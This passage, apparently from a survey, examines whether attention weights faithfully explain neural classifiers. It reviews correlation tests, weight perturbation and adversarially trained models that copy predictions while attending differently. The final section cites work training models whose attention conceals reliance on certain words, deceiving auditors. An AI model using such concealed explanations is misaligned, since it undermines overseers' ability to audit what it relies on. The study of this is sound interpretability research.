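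### Disagreement among the other measures

A weak correlation counts against attention only if the other measure is reliable. Jain and Wallace did not present gradients or leave-one-out as ground truth, and they acknowledged that how strong the correlation should be is subjective. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) examined the use of other measures as a standard. They compared attention with five newer attribution methods, and those five with each other, on 500 test examples from each of five datasets.

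One of the five was LIME, which removes random sets of words. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, and DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a blank input. Grad-SHAP builds on Integrated Gradients, and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT. Both approximate Shapley values, which average a word's contribution over different sets of the other words.

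On DistilBERT, attention rollout had average correlations of 0.05 to 0.27 with the five methods, and most pairs among the five correlated no better (0.00 to 0.29). The exceptions were the two pairs that share a calculation, such as DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP, at 0.39 to 0.60. Even Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which approximate the same quantity, reached only 0.04 to 0.18. A low correlation between attention and any one of these methods is therefore very weak evidence about attention in particular.

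With the recurrent model, by contrast, the five methods correlated with each other at 0.44 or more on film reviews, while attention correlated with them at only 0.11 to 0.25. Four of the five use gradients or something close to them, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence, but LIME, the fifth, still correlated with those four at 0.44 to 0.65. Attention is therefore the outlier for recurrent classifiers of single texts. This doesn't extend to pairs of sentences, since on SNLI attention correlated better with DeepLIFT (0.32) than LIME did (0.17).

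In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, a 2022 interview study, 84% of participants reported encountering conflicting explanations in their daily work. Methods can also disagree when they score a model's internal features instead of words. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found that gradient-based scores for these features agreed strongly with each other but only moderately with SHAP.

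Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by its rank correlation with other methods, which seems right for transformers. They propose instead trying several methods and having people check which explanations match human intuition, perhaps alongside other diagnostic tests, but the human check measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Unimportant words at the bottom of the list

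Kendall's τ gives every pair of words the same weight, including pairs that no reader of a heat map would care about. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) illustrates this with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". Two imaginary methods give "great" by far the highest score, 1.00 and 0.80. The other six words score between 0.01 and 0.06, in opposite orders. The two heat maps would look nearly the same, but τ is −0.43, because 15 of the 21 pairs involve only unimportant words.

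Jukić and colleagues prefer Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves and is 0.99 here. For "a truly dull film", it is 0.89, while Kendall's τ is 0.33. They also found that Pearson values were consistently higher than Kendall values on real models, and took this as a sign that τ penalises trivial differences.

But Kendall's τ and Pearson's correlation are on different scales. For normally distributed scores, a τ of 0.35 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.52 for the same underlying agreement. Importance scores aren't normally distributed, so this conversion is only a rough guide, but it accounts for much of the gap between the two coefficients. When Jukić and colleagues compared DeepLIFT with Integrated Gradients on SST, they found a τ of 0.35 and a Pearson correlation of 0.54 for the recurrent model. On the longer IMDB reviews, they found 0.28 and 0.60, where the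 conversion predicts a Pearson correlation of only 0.43. The excess is consistent with unimportant words adding noise to τ. On DistilBERT, the same two methods reached a Pearson correlation of only 0.20 to 0.27, so changing the coefficient doesn't remove the disagreement. Pearson's correlation can also overstate agreement, because a single word with a very high score in both lists can bring it close to 1 even if the other scores disagree.

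Jain and Wallace had anticipated this objection. They argued that if unimportant words were the whole problem, those words should lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out as much as they lower the correlations with attention. But the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out was on average more than 0.2 higher, except on SNLI. They also pointed to the averaging encoder's higher correlations, but this argument is weaker because the encoder's design partly guarantees them. They conceded that attention might still agree well with the other measures on the few most important words. A coefficient that gives more weight to the top-ranked words would test that better. One such coefficient is rank-biased overlap, which *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) uses alongside Kendall's τ to compare scores for training examples.

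### Hidden states that are nearly alike

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, offer a reason why attention weights over a recurrent network say so little. The network's hidden states are nearly alike, and the closer they come to being identical, as in the earlier variant of "what a waste", the less the output depends on the weights. To measure the similarity they used conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all the states in the text:

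$$\text{conicity}(H) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \cos(h_t, \bar{h})$$

The measure is 1 if all the states point the same way. In ordinary recurrent models it ranged from 0.43 to 0.77, while vectors in random directions would give 0.02 to 0.30.

They suggest that each hidden state had become a summary of the whole text. This might explain why punctuation marks, which made up 11% of the tokens in Yelp reviews, received 28.6% of the attention. A full stop carries almost no information about sentiment, but the hidden state at that position can summarize all the text before it.

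The main remedy adds conicity, multiplied by a constant between 0.1 and 0.5, to the training loss, so the network has to fit the data while keeping its hidden states apart. On IMDB, conicity fell from 0.69 to 0.08 and accuracy fell from 89.5% to 88.5%. Accuracy fell further on the CNN dataset, from 63.1% to 58.2%. On Yelp, the share of attention on punctuation dropped to 3.1%.

Attention in the retrained models also agreed better with gradients, with an average relative gain of 64.84% in Pearson correlation. Much of that figure comes from two tasks with very low starting correlations, bAbI 2 (0.16 to 0.70) and duplicate-question detection (0.19 to 0.58). The median gain over the 14 tasks was only about 31%, and on SNLI the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.51. The average correlation still rose substantially, from 0.54 to 0.76.

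Similar hidden states are probably not the whole explanation. Across tasks, the unmodified models with more similar states tended to have stronger correlations with gradients, when this explanation predicts weaker ones. The newsgroup model had a conicity of 0.77 and a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.48 and 0.16 for bAbI 2. This doesn't refute the explanation, because the tasks differ in many other ways. States can also be very different without each one representing its own word.

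Jukić and colleagues tried to address that last problem with a penalty that keeps each hidden state close to the embedding of its word. The penalty increased agreement among gradient-based attribution methods on all four datasets, for both a recurrent model and DistilBERT. None of those methods uses attention weights as its scores, so hidden states that mix many words seem to make a model harder to explain in general. In both studies, the improvement applies only to the retrained model, so a heat map from the original network is no more faithful than before.

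### What a correlation can establish

Jukić and colleagues hold that a trained model has only one true ranking of the words for each decision, so if two methods disagree, at least one must be unfaithful. Neely and colleagues doubt that a single ideal ranking exists, and their case is stronger because two methods can disagree while each correctly measures the effect of a different change to the input. For example, in a review where "waste" and "awful" are redundant, leave-one-out gives both words a score near zero because it deletes one word at a time, while LIME gives both a high score because some of its random deletions remove both.

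Redundancy of this kind may be common. Jukić and colleagues found that attribution methods agreed less on texts the model had learned easily than on ambiguous ones (average Pearson correlation 0.28 against 0.48 on a dataset of subjective and objective sentences). They suggest that an easy text contains so much evidence for its class that small changes hardly affect the prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* states the general rule that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that they make the same choices, such as what counts as removing a word.

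Agreement is also weak evidence, since two methods may agree only because they share a calculation and its errors. Jukić and colleagues acknowledge that judging a method by agreement assumes most methods are close to the truth, which nobody has verified.

Of these measures, only leave-one-out observes the effect of deleting a word instead of estimating it, so its correlations with attention, which range from 0.05 to 0.44, are the most informative in Jain and Wallace's comparison. They show that attention weights in these recurrent models are a poor guide to how words rank by the effect of deleting them. But τ mostly counts pairs further down the ranking, so the correlations don't show whether the one or two words with the highest attention weights matter more than the rest. Testing that requires removing the top-ranked words and checking whether the prediction changes.

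## Changing the weights of a trained model

Deleting a word from a text also changes the hidden states at other positions, so it tests the encoder and the attention layer together. To test the attention layer alone, one can change only the attention weights in the weighted sum, keeping the text, the hidden states and all learned parameters fixed. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, did this to test whether the most heavily weighted items matter most. They call this the lowest standard of interpretability that attention might be expected to meet, because the test ignores everything the network does before the attention layer.

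### Removing the largest weight

Serrano and Smith trained 24 text classifiers, using six architectures on each of four datasets. On one dataset, the classifiers sort Yahoo questions into ten topics, and on the others they sort IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews by rating. Three of the architectures have one attention layer over all the words. The other three are hierarchical, with one attention layer that combines the words of each sentence and another that combines the sentences. In the hierarchical models, Serrano and Smith altered only the layer over sentences. To remove a word or sentence, they set its attention weight to zero and rescaled the other weights to add up to 1. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero, which never happened during training.

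Removing the item with the largest weight almost always changed the output more than removing a random item did. Most exceptions occurred when the two weights were nearly equal. But the difference in effect was often tiny, even when the weights differed by 0.4. In the hierarchical recurrent models, removing the highest-weighted sentence changed the predicted class when removing a random one did not in only 7.6% to 12.2% of texts, depending on the dataset. In 84.2% to 89.6% of texts, neither removal changed the class.

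These models usually attend to ten sentences or fewer, so one would expect the top sentence to matter more often than it does. Serrano and Smith suggest that some of the evidence is repeated. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which would be enough to support the prediction. In that case, the unchanged prediction shows only that other sentences could replace the top one.

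Rescaling also affects the output itself, because it passes the removed weight to the remaining items. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) reports an extreme case. At positions where a trained transformer's attention layer needed to add nothing, it put 99.29% of its attention on the first token, whose value vector was close to zero. Removing that token and rescaling changed the output about six times as much at those positions as at positions that barely used the token. Although the token had contributed almost nothing to the output, its large weight had left very little for the other tokens.

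### Removing weights until the decision changes

To deal with repeated evidence, Serrano and Smith removed items one at a time from the top of a ranking until the predicted class changed. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. They compared the attention ranking with a random ranking, a ranking by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each weight, and a ranking by that gradient times the weight.

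Here is an invented four-sentence review. The third column is the score each sentence would give by itself, and a total above zero means "positive".

| Sentence | Weight | Own score | Weight × own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | −0.5 | −0.20 |
| B | 0.30 | −0.2 | −0.06 |
| C | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.10 | −1.0 | −0.10 |

The total is 0.24, so the review counts as positive. Under the attention ranking, A and then B are removed first, which makes the prediction more positive, and the class changes when C is removed third. The gradient ranking follows the sentences' own scores, so C is removed first and the class changes after that single removal.

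The trained models behaved similarly. In ten of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Multiplying the gradient by the attention weight usually reduced the number of removals slightly further.

Part of this advantage probably comes from the sign. The gradient ranking starts with items that support the predicted class, while a large weight may belong to an item that counts against it, as with sentence A. The test is therefore fair if a reader takes a dark patch to mean "the reason for this decision", but too strict if they take it to mean "influential in either direction".

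The weights were still of some use. When Serrano and Smith removed only the top-ranked item, removing the one with the largest gradient changed the class less often than removing the one with the largest attention weight in 14 of the 24 models. A sentence can have a large gradient but a weight so small that removing it does nothing. Ranking items by the product of gradient and weight changed the class more often than ranking them by weight alone in all 24 models. This fits the formula for removal in a one-head network, which includes both the weight and the token's own score.

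Recurrent models with one attention layer over all the words often kept their prediction until most of the words were removed, and in some cases nearly all, however the words were ranked. Models whose encoder combined each word only with its close neighbours changed their prediction much sooner, and models without an encoder sooner still. In models without an encoder, attention ranked the words about as well as the gradient did, or better. Serrano and Smith infer that a recurrent encoder spreads the evidence from a few words over many hidden states. The models without an encoder were about 3 to 6 percentage points less accurate than the recurrent ones.

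### Shuffling the weights

Jain and Wallace made a more drastic change. For each test text, they kept the hidden states fixed, randomly reassigned the weights to positions and computed the new output. They did this 100 times and took the median change, which they measured by total variation distance:

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_k |\hat{y}_{1k} - \hat{y}_{2k}|$$

Here $k$ runs over the classes. With two classes, this is the same change in probability used for leave-one-out. If a single word had most of the weight, nearly every shuffle would move that weight elsewhere, so the median change would be large if the prediction depended on that word.

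In the "what a waste" review, shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. Many other texts also had a small median change despite a very large top weight. The clearest exception was the discharge summaries that the model classified as showing diabetes, where shuffling changed the output a great deal. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words are near-certain signs of diabetes, so the prediction drops when those words lose their weight.

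### Searching for the most different weights

Random shuffles may miss alternatives that a directed search would find. Jain and Wallace therefore searched for weights as far as possible from the original ones that kept the output within a tolerance $\epsilon$. They measured the distance between two sets of weights by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(\alpha_1 \,\|\, \bar{\alpha}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(\alpha_2 \,\|\, \bar{\alpha}), \qquad \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p_t \ln \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

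where $\bar{\alpha}$ is the average of the two sets. The result is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) when no position has weight in both. The search looks for $k$ alternatives at once, and it rewards them for differing from the original weights $\hat{\alpha}$ and from each other:

$$\max \; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{JSD}(\alpha^{(i)}, \hat{\alpha}) + \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{JSD}(\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha^{(j)})$$

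$$\text{subject to} \quad \text{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(x, \alpha^{(i)}),\, \hat{y}(x, \hat{\alpha})\big) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } i$$

The tolerance was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. In practice, Jain and Wallace replaced the strict limit with a heavy penalty for exceeding it, then kept the most distant alternative that met the tolerance.

For the "what a waste" review, the search moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace also give one example from each of eight datasets, with output changes of 0.001 to 0.006. Across the datasets, the distance came close to its maximum for many texts. A large top weight made distant alternatives only slightly harder to find. The diabetes summaries were again an exception, but only when the model predicted diabetes. For negative predictions, very different weights gave the same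 output, perhaps because these predictions depend on the absence of telling words, so a heat map has nothing in particular to highlight.

The search can fail, as in the three-token example from the first section, where only the state at "waste" has a negative score. Keeping the output within 0.01 of 0.085 requires a weight on "waste" between about 0.81 and 0.88, so the largest possible distance is about 0.06. If every state had the same score, any weights would give the same output. The search therefore mostly measures how many of the hidden states could produce the prediction by themselves.

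When the model is confident, a tolerance of 0.01 in the output also allows a large change in the score before the final function $\sigma$. With an output of 0.01, the score may rise from −4.6 to −3.9, which raises the output to 0.02, or fall without limit. With an output of 0.5, the score may move by only 0.04 in either direction. In the film review, any hidden state with a score below −3.9 could take all the weight, and the state at "was" presumably had a score near or below that.

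### Tasks that depend on attention

Vashishth and colleagues attribute these results to the choice of task. Besides training models with equal weights, they altered the weights of models trained with ordinary attention. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. For Multi30k, a translation dataset, it instead gives the change in BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations.

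| Dataset | Normal result | Equal weights in training and testing | Equal weights in testing only | Shuffled weights in testing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, topics | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| IMDB, film reviews | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Yelp, reviews | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| SNLI, sentence pairs | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| CNN, questions on articles | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
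| Multi30k, translation | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

The results differ clearly between single texts and the other tasks, but they also differ within the IMDB row. A model trained with equal weights loses only 0.8 points, while a model trained with attention loses 6.3 when its weights are then made equal. Film-review classifiers can therefore do without attention, but one that learned to use it partly relies on the weights. A heat map describes the model that learned to use attention, so the small loss from training without it doesn't show whether the map is faithful.

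Vashishth and colleagues argue that attention over a single text is only a gate, and conclude that its weights do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction. This doesn't follow, because a gate that multiplies one state by 0.84 and another by 0.04 affects the weighted sum exactly as attention with a query would. Whether the weights matter also depends on more than the task. When they shuffled the weights in successive layers of BERT, performance fell substantially on single texts too.

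Their check with human annotators shows that a heat map can be convincing even when the prediction does not depend on it. The annotators judged whether the three most heavily weighted words were relevant to the prediction. On IMDB reviews with shuffled weights, the annotators found these words relevant in only 12% of cases, yet 84% of the predictions were correct, compared with 91% on a separate set of reviews with the original weights. On bAbI questions, however, accuracy with shuffled weights was only 24%.

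Vashishth and colleagues take the large losses in accuracy on paired texts as evidence that attention reflects the model's reasoning there. But the SNLI model would lose accuracy under shuffling even if its weights ranked the words wrongly, because it can use the second sentence only through those weights. *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models* (2018) examined another model of this kind on three sentence pairs. The model gave a different, correct answer for each pair, though the three attention maps looked fairly similar. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues more generally that an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does.

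### Altered weights in transformers

Newer experiments alter attention inside trained transformers, with mixed results. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every layer and head of four language models. This raised attention on these tokens by 16% to 24%. The change had no clear effect on the behaviour of GPT-2 or the smaller of two LLaMA models, seemed to harm the larger one, and had mixed effects on OPT that roughly cancelled out.

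Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens contribute through what their hidden states compute, not through the attention they receive. The evidence for this is weak. In OPT, the average weight rose only from 0.0113 to 0.0131. They also checked the increase only at a distance of five tokens, while the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. The two routes also aren't really alternatives, because in a transformer a token's hidden state can influence later positions only through attention.

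In other experiments, changing the attention weights did affect the model's behavior. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) made all attention weights equal in 180 small transformers. This changed how they handled unfamiliar inputs, and the direction of the change depended on the kind of heads they had. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images, using questions they could answer only with extra internal steps. It removed those steps and changed only where in the image the model attended while answering. Even an ideal placement of attention recovered only 49% to 60% of the lost answers, so the weights caused part of the improvement, but not all of it.

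### Whether an explanation has to be the only one

Jain and Wallace concluded from their search that if very different weights would have given the same output, one cannot say that the model gave this output because it attended to these words. They argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible, so either heat map would be misleading. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) goes further, claiming that several attention patterns can implement the same computation. The experiments support only the weaker claim that different patterns can lead to the same output.

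Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that an explanation need not be the only one possible. A binary classifier reduces a review of, say, 179 tokens to one number, and many different weightings of the 179 states give that number. They point out that shuffled weights reproduced the outputs much less well for CNN questions, where the model chooses among many answers.

This reply is right about how much each item counted. Suppose a student gets 60 in both the exam and the coursework, and the exam counts for 80% of the grade. The exam did make up 80% of this grade, but it would be odd to say that the student got 60 because the exam counted for more, since any other weighting would also give 60. In the same way, attention weights can correctly measure how much of each hidden state entered the sum without explaining why the result was "negative".

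The reply also works if a review contains both "waste" and "awful" and either word alone would be enough for the prediction, because a heat map that highlights one of them shows a true but incomplete reason. The reply doesn't work if the encoder has spread the same sentiment over several states, as in the earlier variant of "what a waste".

Wiegreffe and Pinter concede much of this. They accept that when the question is how responsible each input word was, requiring a unique explanation is well defined, and that attention does not reveal how a model uses its inputs if the model can produce the same prediction with diverse attention weights. Their reply fully defends attention only where an explanation just needs to be plausible, and nobody had claimed that plausible explanations must be unique.

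They also object that the model computes attention weights with parameters it learned together with all the others, whereas Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and searched for new weights separately for each text. Nobody had trained a model that would put its weight on "was" in this review, let alone one that would produce suitable alternatives for every review. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the attention layer might rate their alternatives as unlikely. This objection defeats the claim that the alternative heat map explains the existing model equally well, because that model never computes those weights.

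But the experiments still measure how much the output layer depends on the weights. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of interventions that training prepared the model for. Weights altered only after training would fail this requirement, including those that changed the diabetes predictions. Yet the weights' unfamiliarity explains a large change in output much better than it explains no change, so it may account for part of the 6.3 points lost on IMDB but hardly for the many predictions that stayed the same.

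Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) argue in *Why Attention is Not Explanation* that nobody can change attention alone. This seems too strong for a classifier with one attention layer, where only the output layer comes after attention. Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed when they replaced the weights. Replacing the weights breaks their dependence on the hidden states, but any intervention overrides whatever normally sets the variable. The weights must still add up to 1, so nobody can change one weight alone.

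Altering a trained model's attention weights can't show whether a single set of learned parameters could produce such alternative weights for a whole dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested this by training new models.

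## Training models to attend differently

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained new models and ran four tests on them to find out whether a single trained model could produce very different attention weights for every text. The models have the same recurrent design as Jain and Wallace's and use six of the same two-class tasks: film reviews (SST and IMDB), news topics (AG News and Newsgroups), and diagnoses from discharge summaries (diabetes or not, and chronic or acute anemia). Wiegreffe and Pinter scored the models by F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases the model finds, and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

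### Equal weights

The simplest test is to check whether a task needs attention at all. For each task, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second model with all its attention weights fixed at equal values and compared its F1 with the ordinary model's.

| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
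| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |

A dataset passes if F1 falls clearly. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news datasets, where F1 barely fell, because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They kept SST as a borderline case. The rule is sensible for choosing test cases, but it concerns the task rather than the model. Vashishth and colleagues showed with film reviews that a model can rely on its weights even when another does nearly as well without attention. A pass also doesn't show that the weights rank the words correctly.

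How much a transformer needs learned attention weights also depends on the task. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, replaced the attention weights with a fixed random mixture that ignored the text, and trained the rest of the model. Its accuracy on Yelp sentiment was 92.6%, against 90.6% for a normal transformer. But when it had to look up a value in a list of up to 30 pairs, its accuracy was 11.2%, against 100% for the normal transformer.

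In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) instead took trained transformers and replaced each head's weights with that head's average over many texts. They then trained only a small classifier on top. Scores fell by 8% on average, and stronger models lost more. The loss also depended on the task. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, tagged parts of speech as well as before, but its score for judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 0.47 to 0.31. Where the replacement didn't lower scores, the differences between the texts' heat maps hardly affected the results, so they are unlikely to explain why the model treated the texts differently.

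### Different random seeds

Training starts from random parameters, so two runs on the same data give different models. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models per dataset from different random seeds and measured how far their attention weights were from the original model's, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which runs from 0 to about 0.69. If one model gives two words weights of 0.72 and 0.28 and another swaps them, the JSD is 0.10. Swapping 0.91 and 0.09 gives 0.39.

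When models were retrained with different random seeds, their attention weights changed surprisingly little on SST but a lot on discharge summaries of patients without diabetes. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the very different alternative attention weights Jain and Wallace found for those summaries are less impressive, since ordinary retraining also produces large differences.

This is a fair correction to the earlier experiment, but it doesn't make the heat maps more trustworthy. If the highlighted words depend on the random seed, a doctor may mistake an accident of training for signs of the disease. The maps could still be faithful, because each of the eight models may depend on different words. Stable weights could also be unfaithful, for example if all eight models put their weight on full stops whose representations summarize the preceding text.

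Larger experiments on language models have found both stable and unstable heads. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 designs of small GPT-type models up to 50 times each. They compared every head's weights with those of the most similar head in the same layer of another run. In a model with eight layers, the average similarity was 1.0 (identical patterns) in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Even 0.70 somewhat overstates the heads' stability, because it counts only the best match among the layer's eight heads. Weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small, made the heads considerably more stable.

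*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that attention heads that attend to the previous token emerge at about the same point in training across random seeds, but their positions in the network vary. A finding about the head at one position may therefore not hold for the head at that position when the same model is trained from a different seed.

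### The weights as a guide for a simpler model

Wiegreffe and Pinter next tested whether the learned weights are useful outside the model that produced them. They took a simpler network that processes each word without access to its neighbours, and made it combine the words using weights fixed in advance for each text. The network learned everything else. The table gives the network's F1 score with three sets of weights.

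| Weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |

The recurrent model's weights did best on all four datasets, though only by a small margin on SST. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the weights aren't arbitrary and contain some measure of word importance that doesn't depend on the model.

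The result makes it hard to call the weights arbitrary. But the test measures only whether the highly weighted words help predict the correct answer, not whether the recurrent model relied on them. The weights may also pass on information about context. Suppose the recurrent model puts its weight on "good" in "very good" but on "not" in "not good". The simple network can then classify both phrases correctly without using word order, because the recurrent model already used it to set the weights. Some of the improvement may come from this contextual information rather than from a better choice of words.

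A failure on the test would also be hard to interpret, as experiments with image models show. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) trained a new transformer that copied only the attention weights of a pretrained one. It classified 85.1% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 83.0% for a model trained from scratch and 85.7% for one that started from all the pretrained parameters.

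In *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated this with 20 pretrained models from 11 families. Attention from seven families helped, but attention from the other four made the new model up to 5.1 points worse than one trained from scratch. The failures disappeared once the new model had the same architectural components as the old one. How well the attention picked out the object in the picture did not predict success. So attention weights that work well in one model can fail in another just because the two are built differently.

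### The same predictions with different attention

The last test answers the objection to Jain and Wallace most directly. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole new model, which they call the adversary, to copy the ordinary model's predictions while attending to different words. Its training loss for one text is

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

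where $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the ordinary model. The total variation distance (TVD) penalizes any change in the predicted probability. The second term rewards attention that differs from the ordinary model's, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much. The correct labels don't appear anywhere in the loss.

For the phrase "what a waste", the ordinary model's attention weights are 0.114, 0.042 and 0.844. An adversary that used 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 instead would have a KL divergence of about 2.58 from those weights. With $\lambda$ at 0.001, this divergence lowers the loss by 0.0026, so the new weights reduce the total loss only if they change the predicted probability by less than 0.0026. The reduction can be larger in a long review, because the ordinary model gives many words almost no weight, and putting weight on those words raises the KL divergence steeply.

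This training has to find one set of parameters that works for the whole dataset, unlike the search for single texts. Wiegreffe and Pinter repeated it with many values of $\lambda$ and plotted the change in prediction against the distance in attention, both averaged over the test texts. If attention were closely tied to the predictions, the curve would rise steeply from the start. If attention is easy to manipulate, the curve stays flat and rises only near the end. Each table entry gives the distance in attention (JSD) followed by the change in prediction (TVD).

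| Dataset | $\lambda$ = 0 | Best F1 with distance above 0.4 | $\lambda$ = 0.001 | $\lambda$ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.098, 0.012 | 0.409, 0.015 | 0.646, 0.051 | 0.693, 0.069 |
| Anemia | 0.056, 0.008 | 0.481, 0.017 | 0.576, 0.030 | 0.693, 0.086 |
| SST | 0.075, 0.032 | 0.514, 0.036 | 0.623, 0.038 | 0.624, 0.036 |
| IMDB | 0.043, 0.011 | 0.405, 0.014 | 0.615, 0.022 | 0.691, 0.039 |

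Most of the curves are flat at first. On IMDB, moving the attention from a distance of 0.043 to 0.405 changed the predicted probability by only another 0.003 on average. The adversaries in the third column also had F1 scores within 0.01 of the ordinary models'. These figures make the adversaries look slightly better than they are, because Wiegreffe and Pinter used the test texts to pick the best value of $\lambda$ and, on SST, the best stage of training.

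The diabetes model performed worse as its attention moved further from the original, with F1 falling from 0.775 to 0.690 at a distance of 0.646. Its predictions began to change almost as soon as its attention did, which fits Jain and Wallace's finding that a few telling words decide those predictions. On SST, attention could change greatly with little effect on predictions, as one might expect on a task that hardly needs attention.

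Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that the flat curves support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but argue that Jain and Wallace's search greatly exaggerated how easy. For the same change in prediction, the search found weights much further from the originals than the trained adversary did. In a review that begins "brilliant and moving performances", the search put all the weight on a single word, while the trained adversary spread it over several.

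They then gave the adversaries' weights to the simple network. Its F1 was 0.700 on IMDB and 0.592 on SST, both well below its scores with equal weights. On diabetes it was 0.503, better than with equal weights but far below the ordinary model's 0.753. Only the anemia weights still worked (0.932), perhaps because the adversary had changed them less. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the adversaries' heat maps are worse than the ordinary ones, and that ordinary attention has learned something meaningful about the words.

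But the low scores also count against attention as an explanation. The IMDB adversary had an F1 of 0.905, while the simple network scored 0.700 with the same weights. The words the adversary attended to were poor evidence of sentiment by themselves, so the hidden states at those positions most likely contained information from other words. If so, the adversary's heat map would highlight the wrong words. Deleting words from its input would settle this, but none of the four tests does that.

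### Where the adversarial training failed

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, examined whether hidden states with larger attention weights contain more information about the model's output. For each dataset, they grouped the hidden states by attention rank, with all the most heavily weighted states in one group, all the second most heavily weighted in another, and so on. They then estimated each group's mutual information with the output, which is how much knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the output.

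For recurrent models with the kind of attention that Wiegreffe and Pinter used, the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.92, measured with a version of Kendall's τ that gives the top ranks more weight. For scaled dot-product attention, the kind transformers use, the average was only 0.45 across three encoders, none of them a transformer.

Wen and colleagues also trained adversaries with Wiegreffe and Pinter's loss on seven classification datasets. The attention shifted, but the correlations fell by only 0.02 to 0.09. This fits the explanation of the IMDB adversary above, in which the heavily weighted states are still informative even though the words at their positions are not. For the same reason, the 0.92 can't show that a heat map over words is faithful. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis connects the output only to the hidden states, not to the input. It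 also averages over a whole dataset, so it doesn't show what any one decision depended on.

Wen and colleagues tried the same training on question answering (bAbI) and on the sentence pairs of SNLI, but it did not produce different attention. This is plausibly because these models can use the question, or the second sentence, only through the attention weights, so weights far from the ordinary ones would probably lose that information. But the paper reports the failure in a single sentence, with no figures and no list of the settings tried, and the failure of one training method doesn't rule out a model with different attention. Even if no such model exists, the ordinary weights may still rank the words wrongly.

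### Whether ordinary models mislead

Experiments with adversarial training show that a model can predict almost exactly as an ordinary one does while attending very differently, at least when it classifies single texts. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi and colleagues (2019) trained accurate models whose attention concealed their reliance on certain words. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a model ignores a forbidden word just because the word receives little attention, especially if the developer had a reason to hide its use.

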